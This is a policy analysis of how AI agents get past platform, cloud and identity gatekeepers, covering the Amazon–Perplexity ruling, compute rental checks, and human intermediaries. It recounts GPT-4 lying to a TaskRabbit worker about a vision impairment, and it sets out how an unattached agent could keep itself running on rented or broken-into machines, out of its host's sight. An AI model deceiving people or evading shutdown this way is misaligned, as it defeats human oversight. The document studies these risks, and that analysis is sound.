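SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The court defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, following the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so they do not enter Amazon's systems. The court then considered whether Perplexity enters by using the Assistant as its tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is neither. The judges concluded that the customer,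 who sets the task, is the tool's user. Perplexity receives screenshots and returns instructions, but that alone does not amount to entering Amazon's computers.

The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Comet's visits counted as hacking, customers who used it could face criminal charges for helping. The Californian law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person gained access or caused it, so Amazon's claim under that law was likely to fail too.

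*Power Ventures* did not settle the matter, because that decision was mostly about authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook. The law firm Ropes & Gray also notes that Power Ventures directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, whereas Perplexity acts through the customer's browser.

The argument's weakest step is from "the Assistant is a tool" to "the customer is the one using it", because being a tool does not establish who is using it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser's autofill function. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers control how the Assistant moves around the store, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in (Reuters, carried by Stockopedia).

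The court's answer depends heavily on the route the data takes. The result might be different if the browser ran in Perplexity's data centre, even if the same model chose the same clicks for the same customer. This distinction makes some sense in a law about entering computers, but it is a poor guide to how much control a person has over an agent.

### What the ruling leaves open

The judges limited their decision to access under the two statutes and to the evidence before them. They said a developer with greater control over its agent might count as accessing the site. Cooley adds that the result could differ for agents that have more autonomy or connect directly to the website.

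| How the agent works | What contacts the website | Could the developer be liable under the CFAA? |
|---|---|---|
| Like Comet, it follows a user's request in a browser on the user's device | The user's browser | Unlikely |
| It runs on the user's device, but the developer controls it more closely | The user's browser | Undecided |
| It runs on the developer's servers and signs in from there | The developer's servers | Undecided, but the risk is greater |
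| It chooses its own tasks with little direction from a user | Depends on where it runs | Undecided |

This framework is hard to apply to an unattached agent. On the court's reading, the agent cannot break the CFAA because it is not a person, and no customer is directing it. A platform could try to sue whoever released the agent, if it could find them, but blocking the agent with software matters much more.

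The court did not decide the question of authorisation. Commenting on McCarthy's (2026) analysis in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users instead. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to criminalise people who shop with an AI browser, but a platform can act against its own customers without relying on criminal law.

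### Contract terms

In a footnote, the court said that its decision does not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. This is probably the largest gap in the protection that the ruling gives agents. Customers accept Amazon's Conditions of Use when they open an account, so those who send an agent that the conditions forbid break their agreement with Amazon, even though they authorised the agent.

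Closing a customer's account costs a platform less than suing over a purchase such as a printer, and it is a serious penalty for someone with years of orders and subscriptions there. The penalty also falls on the person who may understand the rules least. Goldman warns that if websites rely more on contractual barriers, people may accidentally incur legal liability unless they research the terms of every service they visit.

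A claim against the developer is harder to predict. The data company hiQ defeated LinkedIn's CFAA argument at the Ninth Circuit in 2022, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, according to Ropes & Gray. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. That precedent is strongest against a company that has broken terms it accepted itself. If only the customers accepted the terms, the platform may have to argue tortious interference, meaning that the developer wrongly induced them to break their agreements.

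Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied software that brokers used to buy scarce tickets. He considers the facts murky, but the case suggests that only supplying the tool is not a complete defence. Wilson Sonsini mentions two other possible legal grounds: trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property, such as a server, and a federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works.

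### Proceedings since August

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court denied the request on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

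Amazon's amended complaint, filed on September 21, relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The August decision covers only the evidence the judges had, so proof that Comet works differently could reopen the question of access. The ruling was also an early prediction about who would probably win, not a final judgment.

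The evening before it filed, Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's Conditions of Use. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. The August ruling did not prevent the block, because Amazon was controlling its own website and did not need a court order.

As with the banks' bans, an announced block may not work, and Amazon's earlier blocks failed to stop Comet. Testing whether a particular agent can complete a purchase on the platform is a useful way to check.

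### Security, advertising and the shopping experience

Amazon mainly argues that agents should identify themselves and accept a store's decision about whether to deal with them. It compares them to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants, and to travel agencies that sell airline tickets. The comparison works well for a company that resells someone else's service but less well for software on a customer's own computer, since people do not normally ask a shop to approve their browser.

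*Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's Comet sends private account information to Perplexity's servers. Amazon also complains that Meta's assistant, Muse, does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without being able to see them.

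The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of a cybersecurity risk limited, though the risk may be greater than Amazon showed. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports a recent class action over whether a Comet setting for access to browsing history works properly. If the claim is right, some users have been sharing more than they meant to. But that would support better privacy controls more clearly than a general right for stores to exclude agents.

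Advertising creates a different problem, because sellers often pay a marketplace when a shopper clicks on a sponsored product. If an agent clicks, the seller may pay for an advertisement that no person saw. Fraudsters use bots to produce such clicks on purpose, and a platform that cannot tell their clicks from an agent's may overcharge its advertisers or fail to charge for real interest. If agents identified themselves, the platform could more easily leave their clicks out of the bill. The problem is therefore a good reason to require identification, but a weaker reason to ban agents.

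Amazon also argues that agents spoil the shopping experience because they may miss the best price or product and ignore recommendations based on the customer's history. The judges called this harm abstract and thought customers would blame the assistant they had chosen. They are probably right if an agent chooses a poor printer, but customers might still blame Amazon if an agent ordered the $900 model and Amazon had to handle the return.

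### Users' choice of software

Perplexity argues that customers have a right to choose the AI that acts for them, and that an agent inherits its user's permissions. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a court brief supporting Perplexity for broader reasons. The Institute said that computer crime laws should not penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information. It is also concerned about journalists and researchers who use such tools to study how platforms shape public debate.

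The digital-rights group EFF says that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully the makers of helpful tools. In a brief also signed by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, EFF argued that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon. The judges adopted this description of the system.

These arguments are strongest when the agent does something its user could have done by hand, and weaker when automation changes the effect of the act. One person comparing prices is no burden to a store, but 10,000 agents checking the same page every minute could be. A store may also reasonably want a human buyer when it sells concert tickets or limits each household to one item. A rule could protect users' choice of software and still let platforms limit speed and volume for everyone.

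### Platforms with an assistant of their own

Amazon sells a product that competes with Perplexity's. In May 2026 it replaced its shopping assistant, Rufus, with Alexa for Shopping (Axios, *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026). Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Perplexity has also said that agents let customers avoid the advertising Amazon bombards them with, so both companies have money at stake.

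Amazon also sends its own agent to other companies' shops. Retail Media Breakfast Club's *Amazon Wants Your Store Open*, a podcast, accuses Amazon of a double standard for treating the customer's permission as enough for its own agent but not for anyone else's. Under the principle Amazon applies to Muse, Amazon's own agent should identify itself to those shops and leave if they object. Whether it does so is a better test of Amazon's motives than the company's public statements.

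How long a platform keeps refusing agents probably depends on its motive, as with the banks' restrictions. Agent credentials could satisfy a platform that is concerned only about agents hiding their identity, but not one that is protecting its advertising income.

### Commercial pressure to admit agents

So far, a store that refuses agents loses few sales. The newsletter AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers puts agent traffic below 1% of visits at every major retailer. It also discusses Adobe data suggesting that visitors from AI assistants are about 40% more likely to buy. If these visitors made up 1% of visits, they would account for about 1.4% of orders.

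Even that may overstate what a store loses by refusing agents. People who already intend to buy may be more likely to consult an assistant, as the newsletter points out, and some would have come to the store anyway. The Adobe figure also describes people who visit a store after researching with an assistant, not agents that complete the purchase. Amazon's claim that its own assistant brought in close to $12 billion of extra sales is not an independent measurement and, even if accurate, would mostly be a reason to promote that assistant, not to admit others.

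The pressure on sellers to accept agents could grow quickly if McKinsey's forecast of spending through agents is even partly right. It should be greater for a small shop that struggles to attract visitors than for Amazon, which many shoppers visit first.

A partnership between two companies is weak evidence that one will admit the other's agents. In November 2025 Amazon blocked several of OpenAI's crawlers, including the one that fetches live information for ChatGPT (Modern Retail, 2025). It used robots.txt, a file of instructions for visiting software, which is not legally binding (EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*). In February 2026 the two companies announced a partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon (Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*). Yet by September Amazon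 planned to block shopping agents from OpenAI and Google as well as Meta's (TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026).

eBay changed its user agreement in early 2026 to prohibit agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, had moved the other way by partnering with OpenAI in 2025, but Forrester believes that arrangement is over. Marketplaces seem to prefer agents whose terms they can negotiate, and even those agreements may not last.

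### Competition law

US competition law gives platforms little direct reason to admit agents. Even a dominant company is usually free to choose whom it deals with, and the exceptions are narrow. A developer would probably have to show that a platform was using its refusal to gain or keep a monopoly, and a platform with real security concerns could cite them in its defence. New Jersey's attorney general has filed an antitrust suit against Amazon, according to Retail Insight Network, but it is separate from Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

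European authorities have more room to intervene. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp's business service while it investigated. Meta offers its own assistant on WhatsApp, so its position there was much like Amazon's in its own store. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers Amazon's marketplace, also lets users of a large platform authorise other companies to obtain the data those users generate there. That could help an agent read its user's order history, but it does not clearly entitle the agent to place an order.

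## Renting computing power

An agent can keep running after a shop refuses to serve it, but it stops if no machine runs its model. The program that gives an agent its tools and memory fits on a server that rents for a few dollars a month. The model usually needs specialised chips in a data centre, and the owner of those chips can switch the model off.

### Whose machines run the model

Many agents send each step of their work to the company that developed the model. That company keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on machines it controls. If it closes the account, the agent stops until it gets another account or moves to a different model. The developer can also read what the agent is doing, which a bank or shop cannot. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model in largely automated attempts to break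 into about 30 organisations. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them, but a few of the attempts had succeeded.

Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. An agent can run such a model on rented machines, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy. The cloud provider can shut down the machine, but it usually knows much less about what happens on it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that monitoring the content of customers who run their own models might require advances in confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner.

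There is also a middle route. Hosting companies run downloadable models for many customers at once and charge by the amount of text.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What the agent needs to resume |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's service | The developer | A new account there, or another model |
| A hosting company's service | The host | An account with another host of the same model |
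| Machines the agent rents | The cloud provider | Another machine and a copy of the weights |

A developer may sell access to a model whose weights it also publishes, so knowing the model's name is not enough to tell which row applies. If an agent depends on a developer's service, it also matters whether its software would work with a downloadable model. Switching can be as simple as changing a setting, although the agent may then do its job less well.

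### What cloud companies check

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google ask a new cloud customer for an email address, a payment card and usually a phone number that can receive a code. These checks show that the customer can use a working card and phone, but they don't verify the customer's identity to a bank's standard. An agent acting for a person or company can also use that person's or company's details.

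Quotas are a bigger obstacle to running a large model. New accounts at AWS and Google often start with a quota of zero for the most powerful chips, so the customer has to request an increase. The provider can ask what the chips are for, check the account's payment history, or refuse the request. A successful sign-up is therefore poor evidence that an agent could rent a server with eight high-end chips.

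The provider enforces a quota, but a budget set by the customer on AWS or Google Cloud normally only triggers a warning when spending reaches the chosen amount. An owner who has stopped reading email would miss the warning, and the agent could keep spending until the payment card was declined.

After sign-up, providers look for unpaid bills, cryptocurrency mining, spam and attacks on other computers, and they act on complaints. An agent that pays on time and runs a model without causing complaints may pass all of these checks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* discusses whether providers could spot misuse, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, from unusually heavy use of a model, and says such use probably would not stand out from that of other customers.

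Software has gotten past cloud sign-up checks on a large scale. By late 2022, a group of cryptocurrency miners known as Automated Libra had opened more than 130,000 accounts at several cloud services, at times creating three to five a minute on GitHub. People ran the scheme. It mostly exploited free trials and small amounts of credit, which would not have included a server able to run a large model, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI agent could get access to scarce chips.

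Some model developers check identity more carefully than cloud companies do. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required a government identity document from someone in an organisation before that organisation can use certain models through its developer service. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so collecting accounts is slower than through Meow, where one verified person can open accounts for many companies.

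### Legal duties to identify customers

US law requires banks, but not cloud companies, to identify all their customers. On January 29, 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (rented servers and storage) to verify the identity of foreign customers who opened or kept accounts. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the duty would also have applied to foreign resellers, and the Secretary of Commerce could have restricted customers from particular countries.

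The proposal was about foreign hackers and the training of large models. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that it knew could result in training a large model useful for malicious cyber activity. Being aware of a high probability of this would have counted as knowing. An agent that only ran an existing model would not have triggered a report, and an agent with an American principal would not have counted as a foreign customer.

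The proposal seems to have stalled. Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a policy tracker, records no later step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, from a database of AI policy, also lists it as unfinished. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. The identity checks also rest on Order 13984, which Trump signed in 2021, so a later administration could revive them more easily than the training reports. Order 14110 only directed the department to propose identity checks, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats it as having imposed them on cloud providers.

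US rules that did take effect cover chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, changed its policy on sales to China and Macau in January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bureau now reviews licence applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presuming refusal as before. One condition is that the recipient runs rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

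The rule of November 19, 2026 goes further by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that from 2009 until this rule, the bureau held that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

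The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a common high-end chip, rates about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, and a server with eight reaches about 1% of it. Even a Chinese company could rent that server without bringing the data centre under the rule, as long as rentals by similar customers did not push the total over the threshold.

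| Measure | Whom the provider must identify | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, January 2024 | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Stopping foreign hackers, tracking large training runs | No final rule |
| US export policy, January 2026 | Remote users of certain chips sold to China and Macau | Keeping out barred parties | In force |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Large customers from China, Macau and embargoed countries | Closing a way round the export controls | In force |
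| Indian cybersecurity directions, 2022 | Cloud customers generally | Investigating cyberattacks | In force |

None of these measures was designed for agents. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as a way to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries. India's directions come closest to a general duty because they require cloud providers to record each customer's validated name, address and contact details and the purpose of the rental, and to keep the records for at least five years. These requirements would inconvenience an agent with no legal identity, but an agent using its principal's account would meet them.

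### Tracking use instead of identity

Some researchers propose that providers measure how much computing power each customer uses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that calculate each customer's total arithmetic operations by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use, and the time they run. Providers would report these totals twice a year.

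The totals would identify large training projects more easily than agents. Eight H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, perform about 8 × 10^21 operations in 30 days. Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for training a model at 10^26 operations, about 12,000 times as many. A threshold low enough to flag the eight chips would also flag many ordinary businesses.

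*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* both point out that a customer can also divide its work among several providers. The second paper suggests having providers share information to prevent this. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that identity checks suit training better than everyday use of models, because training customers are few and commit to long jobs, while everyday use involves huge numbers of small requests, often generated by software. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, has argued that identity checks for cloud customers conflict with other regulation, including privacy rules.

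### Permissionless compute markets

An agent could avoid the cloud companies' sign-up checks by using a permissionless market, where no operator approves customers. On Akash, one of the best known, a customer posts a request on a blockchain, machine owners bid on it, and the customer pays the winner from a cryptocurrency wallet. The customer doesn't have to give a name or phone number. A machine's owner can still decline to bid or end the rental.

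High-end chips are much scarcer there. In 2025 Akash's public dashboard showed hundreds of AI chips on the network, some of them gaming cards, while the largest cloud companies each had hundreds of thousands. A large model normally needs several powerful chips in one server with fast connections between them, so a single agent could use fewer chips than the network's total.

Listed capacity may not exist. In April 2024 io.net, another network that pools chips from many owners, found that suppliers had been registering fake hardware to collect its token rewards. Renting a machine and running the model on it is a better test of available capacity than reading a dashboard.

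An agent that has to keep itself running also needs reliable machines. If the owner of a machine rented on Akash disconnects it, the rental ends and the files stored there are lost. The agent would have to keep a copy of its memory and model elsewhere, notice the failure, and arrange another rental. Large cloud providers have outages too, but they store data separately from the machine and compensate customers when service falls below a promised level.

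Actual use of these markets is small. Customers spent at most a few million dollars on Akash in 2025, whereas AWS took in more than $100 billion in 2024. Most published figures come from the networks or from companies with a stake in them. Outsiders can check payments on the blockchain, but they can't tell from a payment whether the customer was a person or an agent, or whether a token subsidy covered the cost.

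Researchers have also spread a single model across scattered machines. In 2022 the Petals project ran a model with 176 billion parameters (weights) on consumer hardware connected over the internet. It produced about one short word a second, which is fast enough for a chat but slow for an agent that has to read long web pages.

Ordinary rental marketplaces may matter more than permissionless ones. People and data centres rent out their machines through the company Vast.ai, for instance. The company is still a gatekeeper, but it asks new customers for little beyond an email address and payment. It accepts cryptocurrency and lists servers with eight high-end chips.

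### What it costs to run a large model

The price of chips limits an agent even when nobody checks its identity. A parameter stored at 4 bits takes half a byte, so a model with a trillion parameters takes about 500 GB. Seven 80 GB chips hold 560 GB, which leaves little working memory for the text the model is processing, and servers usually come with eight. Real models can be larger because developers store some parts at higher precision. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, took up almost 600 GB.

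In 2025 specialist companies commonly charged $2 to $3 an hour to rent an H100 chip, and the largest clouds charged more. At $2 an hour per chip, eight chips cost $16 an hour, or about $11,700 for a month of 730 hours. Each extra dollar an hour per chip adds $5,840 a month. Rental prices change quickly, so the calculation needs a current quote.

| Parameters | Size at 4 bits | 80 GB chips | Monthly cost at $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
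|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 8 | $11,680 | $23,360 |
| 400 billion | 200 GB | 4 | $5,840 | $11,680 |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 | $1,460 | $2,920 |

Most hobbyists can't afford these sums, but $16 an hour is less than many people earn. An agent that could find paid work around the clock might cover it. One server can also handle requests from many agents at once. If 20 agents shared the eight chips, each would need to bring in about $584 a month.

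For a single agent, paying for a model by the amount of text it processes is far cheaper than paying for a whole server. When Moonshot released an earlier version of Kimi K2 in July 2025, it charged $0.60 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $2.50 per million that it wrote. An agent that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million in a month would have paid $85. The cost of a whole server is therefore a barrier mainly to an agent that every host has refused, or that does not want a host to see its work.

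Smaller models lower the barrier for that agent too. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one 80 GB chip. The company said it performed nearly as well as o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model it had released that April. A smaller version needed only 16 GB of memory, which many home computers have. Such models fail more often on long tasks than the largest ones do, but an agent that only has to send messages and keep a simple business going may not need the larger models' reliability. An estimate of what it costs to keep an agent running should start from the smallest model that can do the job, and the size required falls as developers improve small models. Once that model fits on a home computer, a cloud company can no longer stop an agent by refusing to rent to it if the agent has access to such a computer, whether the agent's owner provides the machine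 or the agent has broken into it.

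## People who pass checks for an agent

An agent that cannot pass a test that checks for a human can hire somebody to take it. A human intermediary is a person who passes a check or performs an act on an agent's behalf, for instance by solving a puzzle, taking a selfie or visiting a bank. Making CAPTCHAs and liveness tests more accurate doesn't help, because the intermediary is human. But the agent depends on someone whom investigators may be able to find and prosecutors can charge, and who may keep whatever the agent paid for. These risks are tiny when the intermediary types out a distorted word but considerable when they lend their name to a bank account.

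### CAPTCHA solving as piecework

People were selling CAPTCHA answers long before AI agents needed them. By 2010, a customer's software could send a picture to a company, where a worker typed the answer and software handled the rest. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought answers from eight of these services over several months. The cheapest charged $1 per thousand answers. The median response time was 14 seconds, and 86% to 89% of answers were correct at seven of the eight services.

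Workers' pay for solving CAPTCHAs fell from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to as little as 50 cents. At the lower rate, someone who solved one every 14 seconds would have earned about 13 cents an hour. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a $10,000 program with 30% accuracy would need more than 65 million uses to become cheaper than people. AI models have since changed this comparison.

A worker who solves a puzzle leaves almost no trace on the website, because only the customer's browser connects to it. The puzzle-solving services asked little of their customers. One phoned the researchers to ask whether they had opened the account, and approved it even though the voice on the phone clearly didn't match the name on the account. Motoyama and colleagues thought US law on circumventing technical protections might apply to the companies that sold solutions, but that applying it to individual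 workers would be a stretch. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the real earnings went to organisers who assembled large numbers of workers.

### The TaskRabbit worker

In 2023, OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model had lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA. The story spread widely, often without mention of how much researchers had helped the model. *The TaskRabbit example*, a transcript from ARC Evals, the group that ran the test, shows which steps the model took and which the researchers took.

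The researchers told the model in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and should hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described each page in text. The model wrote the advertisement, offered $20, chose a worker and chatted with him. He opened the account in under half an hour.

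When the model tried to sign in, it faced another CAPTCHA and decided to hand the problem to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot, and he replied with the answer. A second puzzle followed, and he asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and claimed, without being told to, that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but the model left him a review and a tip before submitting the answer, and by then the puzzle had expired. The researchers stopped there, so the model never got into the account.

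The test is good evidence that a language model could deceive a worker who had become suspicious, but weak evidence that GPT-4 could have found, paid and used a human intermediary by itself, because people supplied the plan, money, accounts and browsing. Current agents can browse without help, so the money and accounts are now the more important part of what the researchers provided. The worker took about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 14 seconds at a solving service in 2010, so an ordinary odd-job site suits tasks that can wait.

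### RentAHuman's first two weeks

RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, is a marketplace where agents can hire people directly. The poster describes a task and the proof required, and the platform holds the payment in escrow until the poster approves the work. Agents can post tasks through the website or through software connections.

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 job postings publicly visible on February 20. Two coders independently labelled each posting, first as relevant to security or not, then by type of abuse. Their agreement score on security relevance was 0.86, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mehta and Deshkumar found six types of abuse.

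| Type of abuse | Postings | Median offer per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Representing another person's profile in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social-media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
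| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assistance with a one-time passcode |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange, including its identity check |

The study's headline price of $25 per worker is the median for all the postings except two satirical ones, and most of the abusive classes offered less. The amount of abuse is less certain than the coders' agreement suggests. The abusive classes add up to 35 postings, but the study's test of screening rules counts 51, so the share is between about 11% and 17%. Some of the labels are also broad enough to include tasks that may be harmless, such as a call about a library's opening hours or a request to bring someone a cold drink at a set time in Barcelona.

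Posters had used software connections for 99 of the 303 jobs. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, too fast for someone writing each one by hand. But a simple script written by a person would produce the same pattern, so the postings don't prove that an autonomous agent decided to hire anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar call 99 a minimum because software can also operate the ordinary website, but it is a minimum only for automated posting, not for hiring by agents on their own initiative.

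Later evidence suggests that people post most of the listings. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. The platforms labelled 676 as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Outsiders cannot verify the labels, and in February RentAHuman had labelled all 99 automated postings as human. However, RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

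On marketplaces where AI agents can hire people, workers have far outnumbered tasks. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, about a thousand for every task listing in the May sample. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that a *WIRED* reporter offered himself at $5 an hour and no agent approached him. Two similar marketplaces that YeckehZaare searched in May had one listing between them. These numbers are weak evidence of how often agents hire people elsewhere, since an agent can pose as an ordinary customer on TaskRabbit or a freelancing site.

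### What 100 accounts would cost

Workers seem to have filled only about 2.4% of the places advertised in the 303 postings covered by Mehta and Deshkumar. The study reports that 295 of the postings, or 97.4%, were wholly or partly filled. That cannot be right, because it also lists 168 postings as still open and another 50 as cancelled. It attributes 194 of the 295 to nine partly filled postings, which makes sense only if the 295 are places rather than postings. Many postings sought several workers, and together they offered 12,049 places, which gives the 2.4% rate. One of the study's tables gives an even lower rate, 0.8%.

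Suppose someone wants 100 email accounts and offers the median price of $13 for each. In the table, we assume escrow returns the money for unfilled places.

| | Usable accounts | Total paid | Cost per usable account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers fill every place and all the accounts work | 100 | $1,300 | $13.00 |
| Workers fill every place, but a quarter of the accounts fail after payment | 75 | $1,300 | $17.33 |
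| Workers fill 2.4% of the places and all the accounts work | 2 or 3 | $26 or $39 | $13.00 |

A low fill rate limits how many accounts the buyer gets, but it doesn't raise the price of each one. At 2.4%, the buyer would have to advertise about 4,100 places to get 100 accounts, which is a third of all the places on the site in February. That many postings would be hard for even an inattentive platform to miss.

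But the average is a poor forecast for any one buyer, because most of the filled places belonged to a few social-media campaigns. One advertisement for 15 email accounts drew 87 applications, so a lack of willing workers was not the obstacle there. Posters may have ignored applicants or lost interest. They may also have completed the deal elsewhere, since 18 postings directed workers to contact or payment outside the platform.

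Some posters may also have taken the work without paying. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application, so no payment was due. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. One test can't establish how often this happens, but the official fill rate may miss unpaid work.

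### Lending a name, an account or a home

Email accounts cost little to replace, but to hold money or earn a salary, an agent may need a person to lend it something more permanent. Money mules receive stolen or suspect funds in their own accounts and pass them on. Unlike the fabricated people discussed earlier, mules and company nominees pass identity checks with genuine documents and their own faces.

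Offers on RentAHuman suggest that such help can be inexpensive. One poster offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account at a financial platform and attracted 35 applicants. The referral jobs offered $3 to $5 for completing a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. That was less than the $12 to $15 offered for a new email account, even though the identity check would put the worker's verified name on a financial record. Some applicants may not have understood that risk. These figures do not show how many accounts changed hands.

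Schemes involving North Korean IT workers show that this arrangement can work well when the people giving the orders are abroad. The workers take remote jobs at US companies under American names and send wages to their government. The companies expect an employee in the US, so a US resident receives the work laptop and keeps it connected at home while the real worker operates it from overseas.

In November 2025, three American men pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy for lending their identities to overseas IT workers and hosting laptops. According to the US Department of Justice, two of them also took employers' drug tests for the workers. The scheme ran from 2019 to 2022 and brought in about $1.28 million in salaries. One man, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, and the other two received at least $3,450 and $4,500. Together that is about 4.6% of the salaries.

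In a larger case, Christina Chapman used her home in Arizona to help North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies under the stolen identities of 68 Americans. The scheme generated more than $17 million. Investigators found more than 90 laptops in her house, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

These cases show that employers' checks failed for years once a resident supplied an address or a face. An AI agent able to do the job could exploit the same weakness. However, the workers were people backed by a government, so the cases do not show that an agent could recruit and manage someone like Chapman. The nearest equivalent on RentAHuman was an ad for someone to represent another person's professional profile in interviews and daily team meetings, at $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours. A related posting from the same source drew 72 applications.

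How much an intermediary can do before someone notices depends on the check. A puzzle solver can work all day without using anything up. A mule's name becomes harder to use once a bank closes the account, because that bank may warn others. In the UK, a mule's record can stay on the fraud-prevention database Cifas for six years. A person who has passed identity verification can use that verification for many accounts only if the gatekeeper allows it, as Meow does for people who own several companies.

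### What a platform can screen

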